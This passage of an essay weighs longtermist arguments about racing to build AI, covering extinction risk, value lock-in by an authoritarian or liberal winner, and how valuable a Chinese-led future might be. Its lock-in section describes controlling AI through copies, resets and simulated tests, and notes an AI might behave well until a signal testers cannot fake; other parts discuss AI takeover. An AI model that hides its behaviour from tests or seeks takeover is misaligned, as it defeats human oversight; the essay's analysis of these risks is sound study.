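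Person-affecting views hold that we should mainly benefit people who exist already or will exist anyway. Extinction is still terrible on these views, since it would kill everyone alive, but the 10¹⁶ missing lives drop out. Delay becomes expensive too, because people die while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 more years on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400. If x is the risk that it kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

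(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

This compares an immediate launch with never launching. When Bostrom lets safety improve over time, waiting is often better, but the best delay is typically less than ten years. About 170,000 people die every day, which is roughly 0.75 percent of humanity each year. On a person-affecting view, a year's delay would have to remove about three quarters of a percentage point of extinction risk to save more living people than would die during it, but on the total view a ten-millionth of a percentage point would be enough to justify the delay.

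A critic on LessWrong noticed that Bostrom's simple model also implies that killing 97 percent of people would be worthwhile if the other 3 percent got 1,400 years each, since that averages 42 years per person across the original population. Most of us would be horrified by that trade. Bostrom doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete account of ethics, and he has left the impersonal analysis for later work. But the calculation explains how someone can take extinction seriously and still want to develop advanced AI quickly.

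The person-affecting view also changes how much it matters which state leads. If either state would cure ageing and share the cure, people alive today would get most of the benefit whoever won, and r would be close to 1. If the winner kept the cure for its own citizens, r could be far lower.

For people who give priority to preventing suffering, extinction may be less bad than on the total view, or even better than many futures in which we survive, because it would end all human suffering along with all human joy. They would ask which winner, or which AI, was most likely to create suffering on a huge scale. Forethought finds a similar result for views that put a low limit on how good the future can be but no limit on how bad. If a good life for everyone on Earth is nearly the best possible outcome, while an evil civilisation could fill 10²² star systems with misery, even a tiny chance of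 such a civilisation could make survival bad in expectation.

One commenter thinks vast numbers of miserable lives are unlikely, because people who found their lives worse than death could end them. That is only reassuring if they are free to do so. A pig on a factory farm isn't, and a tyrant's prisoners or an AI's digital workers might not be either.

Some reasons to fear extinction also don't depend on adding up wellbeing. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, thinks we owe loyalty to the shared project of humanity, including the search for knowledge and the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren. Someone who accepts this can give survival a high priority without believing that ten trillion possible people lose out every second.

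### If artificial minds replace us

An AI takeover might leave a civilisation of artificial minds that explore, make friends and enjoy themselves, rather than an empty universe. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has asked when AI that doesn't share our goals would still be a good successor, and suggested that this might be the highest-impact question in moral philosophy.

The impartial view doesn't require future people to be human. Bostrom defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, so our replacement by something better need not be a catastrophe. But he also describes a rich, capable civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, so nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. Whether an AI takeover should count as having zero value depends heavily on which of these futures it would bring.

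*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that many people assume the worst about unaligned AI because they imagine a "paperclip maximizer", a machine that turns everything into some pointless object. Real systems might have less alien preferences. A commenter replies with reasons to expect less value from unaligned AI than from human control, but admits that none of them makes a clear and strong case.

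Christiano considers an AI's preferences much more important than its experiences, since a powerful AI will shape everything that comes after it. A happy AI might build billions of unhappy ones. Evolution may have produced pain because pain is a simple way to control behaviour, and an AI indifferent to suffering might use it for the same reason.

Suppose every failure to survive is an AI takeover, and the future that follows is worth 0.3 times as much as the liberal-led one. The break-even risk in the running example then rises from 11 to about 14 percent at r = 0.8, and from 36 to 54 percent at r = 0.1. The second increase is larger because someone with these estimates thinks an authoritarian victory is worse than an AI takeover. That view is strange unless they have specific reasons to think that human rulers would be crueller or more wasteful than minds nobody intended to create.

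A takeover could also be worse than zero. If other intelligent species will eventually arise in our part of the universe, an expanding AI with no moral value might not leave room for them, as extinction would. One commenter on Christiano's question concludes that such a takeover would be much worse than our destroying ourselves with nuclear weapons. Zero is therefore a reasonable placeholder for a takeover, though someone who is confident about either kind of successor should change it.

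Forethought points out that civilisation would survive an AI takeover, even if every human died. So people who think that only the survival of civilisation has lasting effects have no longtermist reason to work on aligning AI. Someone who worries about misaligned AI for longtermist reasons already believes that the values of whoever takes control can last.

### If the danger never passes

Estimates such as 10¹⁶ lives assume that humanity will probably survive for a very long time once it gets through the present dangers. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, asks what happens if it doesn't. Suppose every century has the same value, v, and the same probability of extinction, h. The expected value of the future is

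v × (1 − h) / h

If the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving one century, a 64 percent chance of surviving two, and a 51 percent chance of surviving three. Added up over all future centuries, these chances total four, so the expected future is worth only four centuries. If the risk is 0.1 percent, it is worth almost a thousand centuries.

Removing this century's risk would lengthen humanity's expected future from four centuries to only five, because the survivors would face the same 20 percent risk in the next century. Cutting the risk by a tenth would add a tenth of a century. Those benefits are large but not astronomical, and many people who consider extinction overwhelmingly important do so partly because they think the risk is high. Thorstad argues that a high, persistent risk makes saving the future less valuable, because it makes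 that future short.

The stakes of lock-in shrink by the same factor. A dictatorship can't oppress people for a million years if humanity will probably go extinct within five hundred. If a century under authoritarian leadership is worth 0.8 of a century under liberal leadership, four authoritarian centuries are worth 3.2 liberal ones, and r is still 0.8. Thorstad's objection therefore weakens the case for putting either danger ahead of poverty or disease, but doesn't change how the two dangers compare with each other.

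It also makes waiting riskier. If the 20 percent comes from dangers other than AI, the risk of extinction during a ten-year pause is about 2 percent. To justify that risk, the pause would have to make AI substantially safer. The risk reduction of a millionth of a percentage point from the astronomical waste argument would be far too small.

Longtermists can restore the high stakes by supposing that we live in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will fall sharply if we survive. Thorstad's model gives the value of reducing this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent, in centuries of human life at its present value:

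| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Spending a lot to survive a dangerous period makes sense only if the period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 percent daily chance of dying. The first is in danger for a weekend, so it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. The second is in danger for a year and will almost certainly die anyway, so they might as well enjoy themselves.

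In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, argued that the danger could pass because societies care less about extra consumption as they get richer and spend more on safety. Faster growth might then improve our long-run chances even if it added risk in the short run, which is a longtermist argument for haste. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that governments seldom spend as much on safety as they should. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect one toward it.

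A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* defends something close to Aschenbrenner's view, arguing that richer and smarter people would keep spending more to avoid extinction, and would spend the most if they had an enormous future to protect. *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies differently, quoting Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years.

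That reply is strong because even a small chance of safety can account for most of the future's expected value. If we are 90 percent sure that the risk will stay at 20 percent per century forever, and give a 10 percent chance to its falling to 0.01 percent after two centuries, the expected future is worth about 640 centuries, compared with four if the risk were certain to stay at 20 percent. Thorstad's argument succeeds against someone who is certain that the danger will persist, but few of us can be certain what the risk will be in the thirtieth century.

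Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI ends the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage every other risk. That possibility is hard to ignore in a contest over who leads in AI, because the winner might determine the later risk. Suppose a century under authoritarian rule is worth half as much as a liberal one. If the authoritarian state reduced the risk to 1 percent per century through total surveillance, while a liberal-led world stayed at 20 percent, the authoritarian future would be worth 49.5 liberal centuries and the liberal future 4. The value ratio would be about 12, and an impartial person would want the dictator to win. If instead the liberal state achieved 1 percent and the authoritarian state stayed at 20, the ratio would be 0.02.

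Either state might be the safer ruler. A dictator could watch every biology laboratory, but might also silence the scientists who reported an accident. Thorstad doubts that political unity alone would reduce risk enough. A country with 5 percent of the world's people already has a twentieth of the world's reason to prevent extinction, so unifying the world would make prevention at most twenty times as important to whoever governed. That added incentive seems likely to reduce risk far less than a very long future would require, so the case for either ruler would have to depend on what its AI could do to prevent disasters.

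## How a lead in AI could become permanent rule

To rule the far future, an authoritarian state that won the AI race would have to turn its lead into power over every other country, then keep that power and much the same values long after its present leaders were gone. If it failed at either, its victory might cause terrible harm for a century rather than a million years.

### From a lead to a decisive advantage

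Mateusz separates four theses that the case for racing rests on: AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, it would be good for the United States to have that advantage, the country could get it soon enough to justify the huge investment, and racing is its best option even if rivals react with hostility. Most advocates of racing argue for the last thesis and take the others for granted. Mateusz thinks the United States probably couldn't get a decisive advantage in present conditions. It was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet by Mateusz's count it failed in all three wars to install the government it wanted. China is much stronger than any of those opponents and has nuclear weapons. Mateusz also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where at most a few hundred people with Stone Age tools have fought off attempts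 to make contact. That example is weaker, because no modern state has had much reason to conquer the island.

When Mateusz wrote this in 2025, it was also unclear whether AI would soon speed up its own development. That is less doubtful now, but a state whose AI is improving rapidly still might not get far enough ahead of a rival whose AI is improving too.

A small lead in AI might not be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level, AI will defeat anything weaker, including AI from the level just below. But if progress is smoother than that, AI at level 30 might dominate AI at level 15 without dominating AI at level 29.

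They give several reasons why a large lead would be hard to get. An AI can design a better drone overnight, but someone still has to manufacture a million of them, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. Catching up also tends to be easier than staying ahead. For example, a rival can train its own model on the answers the leader's model gives to customers, a technique called distillation.

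The rival could also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security, on which only the highest level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025 experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3. Theft could erase a year's lead in an afternoon if the rival had the chips and skill to use the model. A state that couldn't steal the model might sabotage or bomb the data centre, especially if it expected to be permanently subjugated otherwise.

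They admit that none of this is conclusive. AI might help companies secure their systems, and a government might not dare to bomb a nuclear power's data centres.

The strongest reply is that AI progress may accelerate. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill expects that if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, even a small lead could soon become decisive. Suppose AI's capability first doubles in twelve months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A rival six months behind on the same path has half the leader's capability in month 18, when the leader completes its second doubling. After 22.5 months, the leader has completed four doublings and the rival only one, so the leader is at least four times as capable. If every doubling took a year, a leader six months ahead would always be about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. No such acceleration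 can go on forever, but it might last long enough to make a small lead decisive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that rapid self-improvement would also make humans more likely to lose control, in which case no state would have a decisive advantage. That is a good reason for a government to expect less from racing. But in the expected-value formula, it matters just as much which state wins, because q and r describe only the futures in which humanity survives. S already covers the risk of losing control, so we would count that risk twice if we also used it to lower the chance of a decisive advantage.

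Because of their doubts, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the prisoner's dilemma, in which a state got 4 by racing alone and 3 if both held back. They reduce the payoff for racing alone to 3 and, because of the catastrophic risks, the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. A state that is sure its rival will hold back now gets 3 whether or not it races. But if the rival races, the state still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so a government with the slightest doubt about its rival would do better to race. Holding back can be the better choice only if it makes the rival less likely to race, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would.

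### What a winner would do next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks what America would do if it built AGI a year or two before China. China's leaders would then know that AGI was possible and would have every reason to build their own quickly. America could hack their projects. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share the technology to persuade China not to build its own, or enjoy a year of rapid economic growth and let China catch up. Gwern suspects that governments would choose whatever was easiest, and thinks that "ask the AGIs for an idea" isn't a serious plan if the AGIs can only suggest things the government is unwilling to do.

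The record suggests that the United States would hesitate to attack a rival to keep it from catching up. Mateusz points out that it did not launch a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1950s or attack Pyongyang in the early 2000s. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing Moscow, but Gwern says that the plan, though viable in theory, was never going to happen.

This evidence is about a democracy, though. Mateusz asks whether America could impose its values without doing unacceptable harm, and a dictator might accept much more harm. A lead that isn't enough for America to impose its values could therefore be enough for China. If so, an American lead would probably leave a world with several powers, while a Chinese lead might not. That gives an impartial person some reason to care who leads, even if they expect America to waste its advantage.

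Hacking might be more acceptable than bombing. Mateusz doubts that it would work, because Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare and China would be a much harder target. AI agents have become far better at hacking since Mateusz wrote, so this objection is now weaker. But sabotage only delays a rival, so the leader would have to keep doing it until it had a more lasting advantage.

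Forethought describes a route to permanent rule that wouldn't require a war. A country with a temporary lead could claim resources elsewhere in the solar system, where there is about a billion times as much solar energy as reaches the Earth, and use them to outgrow everyone else. This answers Gwern's question only if AI makes it possible to build industry in space within the year or two that the lead lasts. China might also launch its own rockets, or treat the attempt as an act of war.

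If nobody gets a decisive advantage, Mateusz expects something like the Cold War, with proxy wars, displays of power and AI weapons on both sides. An impartial longtermist would consider this a bad outcome, because the race would have added to the risk of catastrophe without settling whose values shape the far future.

### How AI could preserve a ruler's values

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would let a state that dominated the world preserve almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They assume that AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as a human, and that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a lasting institution and enable it to defend itself. A conqueror could meet the second condition by force.

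By their definition, a feature of the future locks in when people could not have predicted its long-run outcome beforehand, and far fewer outcomes have any real chance afterwards. A dictator who could free everyone tomorrow but almost certainly never will has therefore locked in a dictatorship, as has a dynasty that keeps changing its laws and capital but never gives up power.

Their argument begins with data storage. Suppose a government keeps its constitution on several computers, each of which has a one in 1,000 chance of corrupting any given bit. If it keeps three copies and uses the majority value for each bit, a bit is wrong only when at least two copies fail, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, at least three must fail, which happens about once in 100 million. This works only if the failures are independent. Five copies in one building could all burn in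 the same fire, so the government would spread them around the world and replace any it lost.

A perfectly preserved text can still be unclear. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a technology they never imagined. But founders could spend years explaining their wishes to an AI, which later generations could consult about each new case. They might also leave digital copies of their brains. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could conjure the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

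The government would then need AI that faithfully carried out these wishes. AI could in principle care about nothing except the constitution, whereas human officials always want other things, such as status or their own survival. Nobody yet knows how to build AI that reliably does what its makers intend, and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident suggests that developers are still far from being able to.

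Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant government would find it easier to align AI than today's companies do. Human-level AI would be enough, so the government wouldn't have to control a superintelligence. With no competitors, it could use very slow and expensive methods. The AI's values wouldn't have to match the ruler's perfectly either, since a ruler might prefer an AI that shared most of their values to grandchildren who shared few of them. If alignment proved impossible, misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world, which the calculations here already count under extinction risk.

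To run a country, even a loyal AI has to keep learning, and learning could change its values, as it sometimes changes ours. The government could guard against this in several ways.

- It could start fresh copies of the original AI for important decisions, give them the facts in different orders and take a majority vote.
- It could reset its working systems often, and have copies that had not seen a dangerous idea supervise those that had.
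- It could test its AIs in simulated crises. An AI might wait for a signal that the testers couldn't fake, so supervisors would also try to read its internal workings.

If one argument kept turning AIs against the constitution, the government could ban that argument. It could also end all philosophy or all technological progress. A society that never changed would be easier to control, but it might still be stuck on Earth when the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

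Finally, the government would have to survive disasters and defeat its challengers. The usual estimate of the existential risk from natural disasters is about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years, so the argument only works if an AI civilisation is much sturdier than ours. It probably would be, because diseases don't infect computers and a machine with nuclear power could keep running through the years of darkness after an asteroid impact.

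To deal with human challengers, the government could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain may use, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. That is several times the average income worldwide, but it would be under $900 if the price fell a hundredfold. Less surveillance might be enough, since the government would mainly have to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure about hacking, which might do more damage in a world with one centre of power than in a world with many. They also make an exception for aliens, whom we probably won't meet for billions of years.

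They consider the arguments about storage and challengers solid. They are less sure about loyalty and drift, because they can't rule out every way an AI's values might change. They are most confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for a million years, since it could do so simply by stagnating. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

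All of this concerns what a dominant power could do if it tried. We might be 90 percent sure that a dictator could build a permanent regime and still think it unlikely that anyone will.

### Why earlier dictatorships ended

The economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature or have been unlucky so far. Hitler promised that his Reich would last a thousand years, but it lasted twelve. In excerpts from the chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", published on Econlib in 2005, Caplan stresses the role of succession. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

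A regime that wants to last therefore has to choose its future leaders carefully. But if freer countries exist, it also has to let those leaders learn from abroad, or it will fall behind. They then see that people elsewhere are richer and happier, and lose faith in the system. Caplan concludes that the greatest technological danger is anything that solves the succession problem, and the greatest political danger is movement toward world government.

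AI would remove some of the causes that ended or softened past regimes, but others would remain as long as the regime had rivals.

| Cause | Example | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat by another country | The Allies destroyed Nazi Germany | Little, unless the regime gains a decisive advantage |
| Comparison with freer countries | Soviet party members lost faith in communism | AI officials might not be tempted, but human ones still would be |
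| Death of the ruler | Deng changed course after Mao | An AI could go on pursuing the ruler's aims, or medicine could keep the ruler alive |
| Coups and revolts | Romania's army abandoned Ceaușescu in 1989 | Loyal AI soldiers would not change sides |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A dominant state could control inventions until there was nothing important left to invent |

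A dictator could use AI to become much safer at home without conquering anyone. The dilemma Caplan describes would ease too, since AI systems could do the research that keeps the country competitive without its future leaders studying abroad. But a foreign army could still defeat the regime. Permanent rule over one country is easier to imagine if that country already dominates the world, or if technology makes defence much easier than attack.

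We shouldn't put too much weight on death as a limit on dictators' rule, either. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, so most must lose power in other ways first. But Stalin and Mao, who were not average dictators, both held power until they died.

In the same chapter, which he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, uses a very simplified calculation in its profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism* to put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent. For that to happen, a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate at least a large part of the world and then entrench itself.

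Those figures estimate the chance of the whole sequence, whereas r describes a future in which an authoritarian state has already won. The chance that matters for r can be many times higher, so it could still matter in a choice about racing even if the overall figures look small. For example, if there were a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian state would come to dominate the world, an overall figure of 1 percent would mean that such a state had a 20 percent chance of making its rule permanent.

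Caplan's worry about world government also applies to some alternatives to racing. An international agency with the power to inspect every data centre might prevent a reckless project, but a later tyrant might use the same power. 80,000 Hours takes this danger seriously but isn't sure how to weigh it against the need for strong institutions to prevent catastrophes.

### Whether early winners matter less than they seem to

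Most conquerors have left little behind. The Mongols once controlled about 30 percent of the world's people, but we don't live under Mongol law. It is hard to say whether the world would be better or worse today if they had lost. Some longtermists infer that the effects of nearly everything we do will "wash out" over time, except for extinction, because nobody would be left to undo it.

MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which bounces unpredictably for a while but always settles in a slot. In the past, rulers died, couldn't choose the next generation's values and had to deal with rebellions, foreign enemies, floods and new inventions. Advanced AI could end most of these limits on their power. Some victories have lasted even without AI. The Albigensian Crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect, and by 1350 their religion had vanished from Europe. If America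 leads in AI and builds liberal principles into AI-run institutions, the people who wrote the US Constitution might have shaped the far future too.

The roulette ball analogy shows that change can end, but not that it will end soon. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1 percent a year, the probability is 63 percent after a thousand years and over 99 percent after five thousand. That makes lock-in look likely, but it doesn't make the first winner very important. If society doesn't stabilize until the year 5000, whoever won an AI race in the 2020s might have little influence on the outcome.

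The argument that the race matters depends on showing that lock-in could come soon after it. MacAskill gives two reasons why it could. The first is that AI could compress the relevant inventions into a few years or decades. The second is "lock-in escape velocity", meaning that a dictatorship that uses ten secure years to gain another twenty could keep doubling its time in power.

A government's rule can become permanent only if its risk of losing power keeps falling. Suppose each period is twice as long as the last, and the risk is 10 percent in the first period and halves in each one after that. The government then has about an 81 percent chance of never losing power. If the risk instead stays at 10 percent per period, the government has only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and it will eventually fall.

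The winner's values might improve. If there are moral truths that any sufficiently thoughtful civilisation would discover, a Chinese-led and an American-led future might end up with the same values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept this possibility. In that case, their claim that many different values could last would apply only to institutions that refused to think about certain questions.

Convergence makes r close to 1 only if both kinds of state would keep thinking about moral questions, and a dictator might well refuse to. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on having to justify ourselves to people who disagree with us, which a dictator never has to do. A ruler could also design citizens who adored the regime, so that nobody would want to object. If the liberal state found the truth and the authoritarian one didn't look for it, r could be very low.

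It's also possible that almost no leader would choose to bind themselves. Few of us would give up the chance to change our minds, even about things we feel sure of now. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that people may rarely want an institution they couldn't alter later.

Leaders can keep everyone else from changing things without giving up their own freedom to change their minds. If medicine stopped ageing, a dictator could stay in office for a million years and remain free to reconsider. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who trains an AI to imitate him and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such rulers may not intend to shape the far future. They may only want to be safe from a new weapon or a coup next year, and then want the same thing the year after. That seems more likely than a single decision to fix the world's values forever, and it could have the same effect.

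Values might also last without a single winner. If defence is much easier than attack between star systems, whoever settles a system first could keep it forever. MacAskill thinks the energy the Sun gives off in minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy. The leading state might then end up with most of space and its rival with the rest, without either conquering the other.

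He expects about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be to be resolved this century, mostly by events other than human extinction or AI takeover. This moderate view implies that much will still be undecided when the century ends.

### How each uncertain step raises r

These doubts matter for r because the steps have to happen in sequence. Let D be the chance that an authoritarian state that leads in AI gets a decisive strategic advantage. Let K be the chance that it then keeps its power indefinitely, and V the chance that its values stay bad all that time. The probability of a bad lock-in is

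L = D × K × V

If D and K are each 50 percent and V is 80 percent, L is 20 percent. If a locked-in authoritarian future is worth a tenth of the liberal-led one, and all other futures are equally good whoever leads, r is 0.82, as in the earlier option-value example. Someone can therefore believe that permanent authoritarian rule would destroy 90 percent of the future's value and still expect an authoritarian victory to reduce that value by only 18 percent.

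Modest disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about racing. These three people all think lock-in would destroy 90 percent of the future's value, and the break-even risks are for the running example of racing and restraint.

| D, K and V | Chance of lock-in | r | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 73% | 0.34 | 27% |
| 50%, 50%, 80% | 20% | 0.82 | 10% |
| 30%, 30%, 30% | 3% | 0.98 | 6% |

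Restraint carries a 5 percent risk in this example. To improve the liberal side's odds, the person in the top row would accept more than twenty extra percentage points of risk, while the person in the bottom row would accept less than one.

A permanent division of space can have the same effect as a chance of total victory. If an authoritarian state's lead meant that its values would certainly govern a fifth of all resources forever, at a tenth of their potential value, while liberal values governed the rest, r would again be 0.82. This assumes that a liberal lead would leave the authoritarian state with nothing, and that value grows in proportion to resources. So even if a decisive advantage is doubtful, it still matters which state leads, provided that a smaller lead would win a larger permanent share.

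The assumption that all other futures are equally good favors the authoritarian state, because a liberal winner might lock in protections against later tyrants, and an unsettled future could still go wrong. Suppose an unsettled future is worth 0.7, and whichever state leads has a 20 percent chance of locking in its values, worth 1 for the liberal state and 0.1 for the authoritarian one. A liberal lead is then worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76 and an authoritarian lead 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.58, so r, the second divided by the first, is 0.76. That is a bit lower than 0.82, but r still depends much more on the chance of lock-in than on this assumption.

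Extinction might also be less permanent than it looks. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, the odds are better than even that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of space if no civilisation from Earth did at about 50 percent. If both chances are 50 percent, there is only a one in four chance that our part of space would stay empty. If the civilisation that replaced ours did as well as we would have done on average, preventing extinction would be worth only a quarter as much as it seems.

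This lowers r, because r measures the value of the authoritarian-led future relative to extinction. If the two human futures are equally likely and worth 1 and 0.82, their average value is 0.91, so extinction would be worth 0.75 × 0.91 = 0.6825 instead of zero. With that as the baseline, r is (0.82 − 0.6825) / (1 − 0.6825), or about 0.43, and the break-even risk rises from 10 to 23 percent.

But an expanding AI might leave no room for newcomers, so the adjustment applies much more to a pandemic or a nuclear war than to an AI takeover. Takeover is the main extinction risk that racing is supposed to increase.

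## How different a liberal-led and an authoritarian-led future would be

Several of the calculations so far have assumed that a locked-in authoritarian future would be worth a tenth as much as a liberal-led one. That figure needs to be justified, and China's treatment of dissidents today isn't enough on its own, because an authoritarian future could contain trillions of people living under a government that no longer had anyone to fear.

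### Life under the Chinese Communist Party

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) tries to imagine a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). OscarD isn't American but has many American friends, and wondered whether those friendships were the only reason for supporting the United States in the AI race. The essay judges futures by how well people's lives go and gives no separate weight to democracy or human rights. By that standard, some common complaints about the CCP matter less over the long run than we might expect.

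If the Chinese Communist Party ruled the far future, nearly everyone in it would probably be culturally Han Chinese, partly because the Party might have forced minorities to assimilate. The persecution of Tibetans and Uyghurs in this century would then affect a tiny share of all the people who ever lived. This reasoning is chilling to anyone who thinks the loss of a culture is bad in itself, and OscarD grants that such a future looks considerably worse if diversity matters for its own sake.

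Repression might also ease. Governments police speech partly because speech can lead to revolt. If everyone knew that tiny drones would disable anyone who attempted violence, the Party might let people complain. OscarD admits that secure dictatorships have rarely eased repression, and that free speech may not be worth much if it can't change anything. Central planning led to economic disasters such as the Great Leap Forward, but a superintelligent planner would probably avoid mistakes on that scale.

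OscarD therefore expects people in a Party-led future to have fairly good lives on average, but thinks that most of the possible value would still be lost. Over the last few centuries, people have come to give more weight to the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. OscarD's impression is that most of these changes began in the West. The best futures may require many more such changes, and a state run by a few Party leaders seems unlikely to seek them. Taiwan shares much of China's heritage but is far more liberal and pluralistic, so the problem seems to be the Party's system of government rather than Chinese culture.

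Part of this argument is circular. OscarD agrees with longtermism and utilitarianism, and counts their greater popularity in the West as a point in its favour. A Confucian in Beijing could apply the same test and prefer China. China also had the Mohists, who taught impartial concern for everyone more than 2,000 years before the English utilitarians. But Aschenbrenner prefers democracies because they can find and correct their mistakes, a reason that doesn't depend on Western values being right.

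Commenters on the essay mostly criticize its picture of the West. One said that the views OscarD would probably like least, such as that some people deserve eternal punishment, are also more prominent in the West, though a survey cited in the same thread suggests otherwise. The same commenter doubted that Western government would outlast the arrival of AGI, and suggested that subcultures might break away with vast computing power and live by their own rules, however cruel. The comments also include a prediction that an efficient economy would run on copies of one AI, or on AIs that shared its values, so pluralism would disappear anyway. These objections raise r because they lower the estimated value of the liberal-led future and leave the estimate for the authoritarian one unchanged.

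Others disagree about which country would share AI's wealth more equally. In the comments on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, one person expected China to, arguing that American growth has mostly enriched the very rich for 50 years. They thought equal sharing mattered at least 100 times as much as free speech. Another replied that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that American voters would get a few chances to change direction before the long-term future was locked in. The point about voters is convincing if lock-in is 20 years away, but there might be only one presidential election left if it is three years away.

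### A narrow target

OscarD's argument depends on an excellent future being much better than a pretty good one. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it is. They call a future "near-best" if it has at least 90 percent of the value of the best feasible future, and "mostly great" if it has at least 50 percent. They think only a narrow range of futures would be even mostly great.

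On the scale these percentages use, a future is worth 0.5 if it would be exactly as good as an even gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. If a happy, peaceful civilisation is worth only 0.05, then a 6 percent chance of the best future and a 94 percent chance of extinction would be better. Most of us would find that hard to believe, and MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that their view isn't intuitively obvious.

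Some longtermists imagine a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are free and wonderfully happy and nature flourishes, and then look for mistakes its inhabitants might not notice. They might stay in one solar system when they could have settled billions of galaxies. They might fill the universe with blissful minds that have no friends or projects when friendship and achievement were what mattered, or pursue friendship and achievement when only bliss mattered. They might also give all of space to whoever arrived first.

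One of these mistakes could ruin the future, even if everything else goes well, if the future's value is more like the product of its scores on the things that matter than their average. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six such things. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. Some lives are like this too, such as that of someone who has a loving family and a good job but is always in severe pain.

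If five independent scores are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their expected product is about 0.03. One future in four would have a product above 0.034, and one in a thousand would have a product above about 0.48.

On this model, small differences between the two winners multiply to give a low r. If an authoritarian-led future would score 90 percent as well as the liberal-led one on each of five factors, r would be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With 20 factors, it would be about 0.12. But one big advantage could push r above 1. If the authoritarian state did twice as well at distributing wealth and 90 percent as well on the other four factors, r would be about 1.3.

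How the average future compares in value with the best one depends heavily on the number of factors, which we don't know. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* suggests that with hundreds of factors the average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the best one's value. The factors are also unlikely to be independent. A society that takes the suffering of pigs seriously will probably do the same for digital minds, so great futures should be more common than the simple model implies. The same critique objects that multiplying positive scores can never produce a future worse than nothing.

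MacAskill and Moorhouse have other reasons for thinking the target is narrow. We could eventually reach around 20 billion galaxies, so if value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect civilisation in our galaxy alone would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

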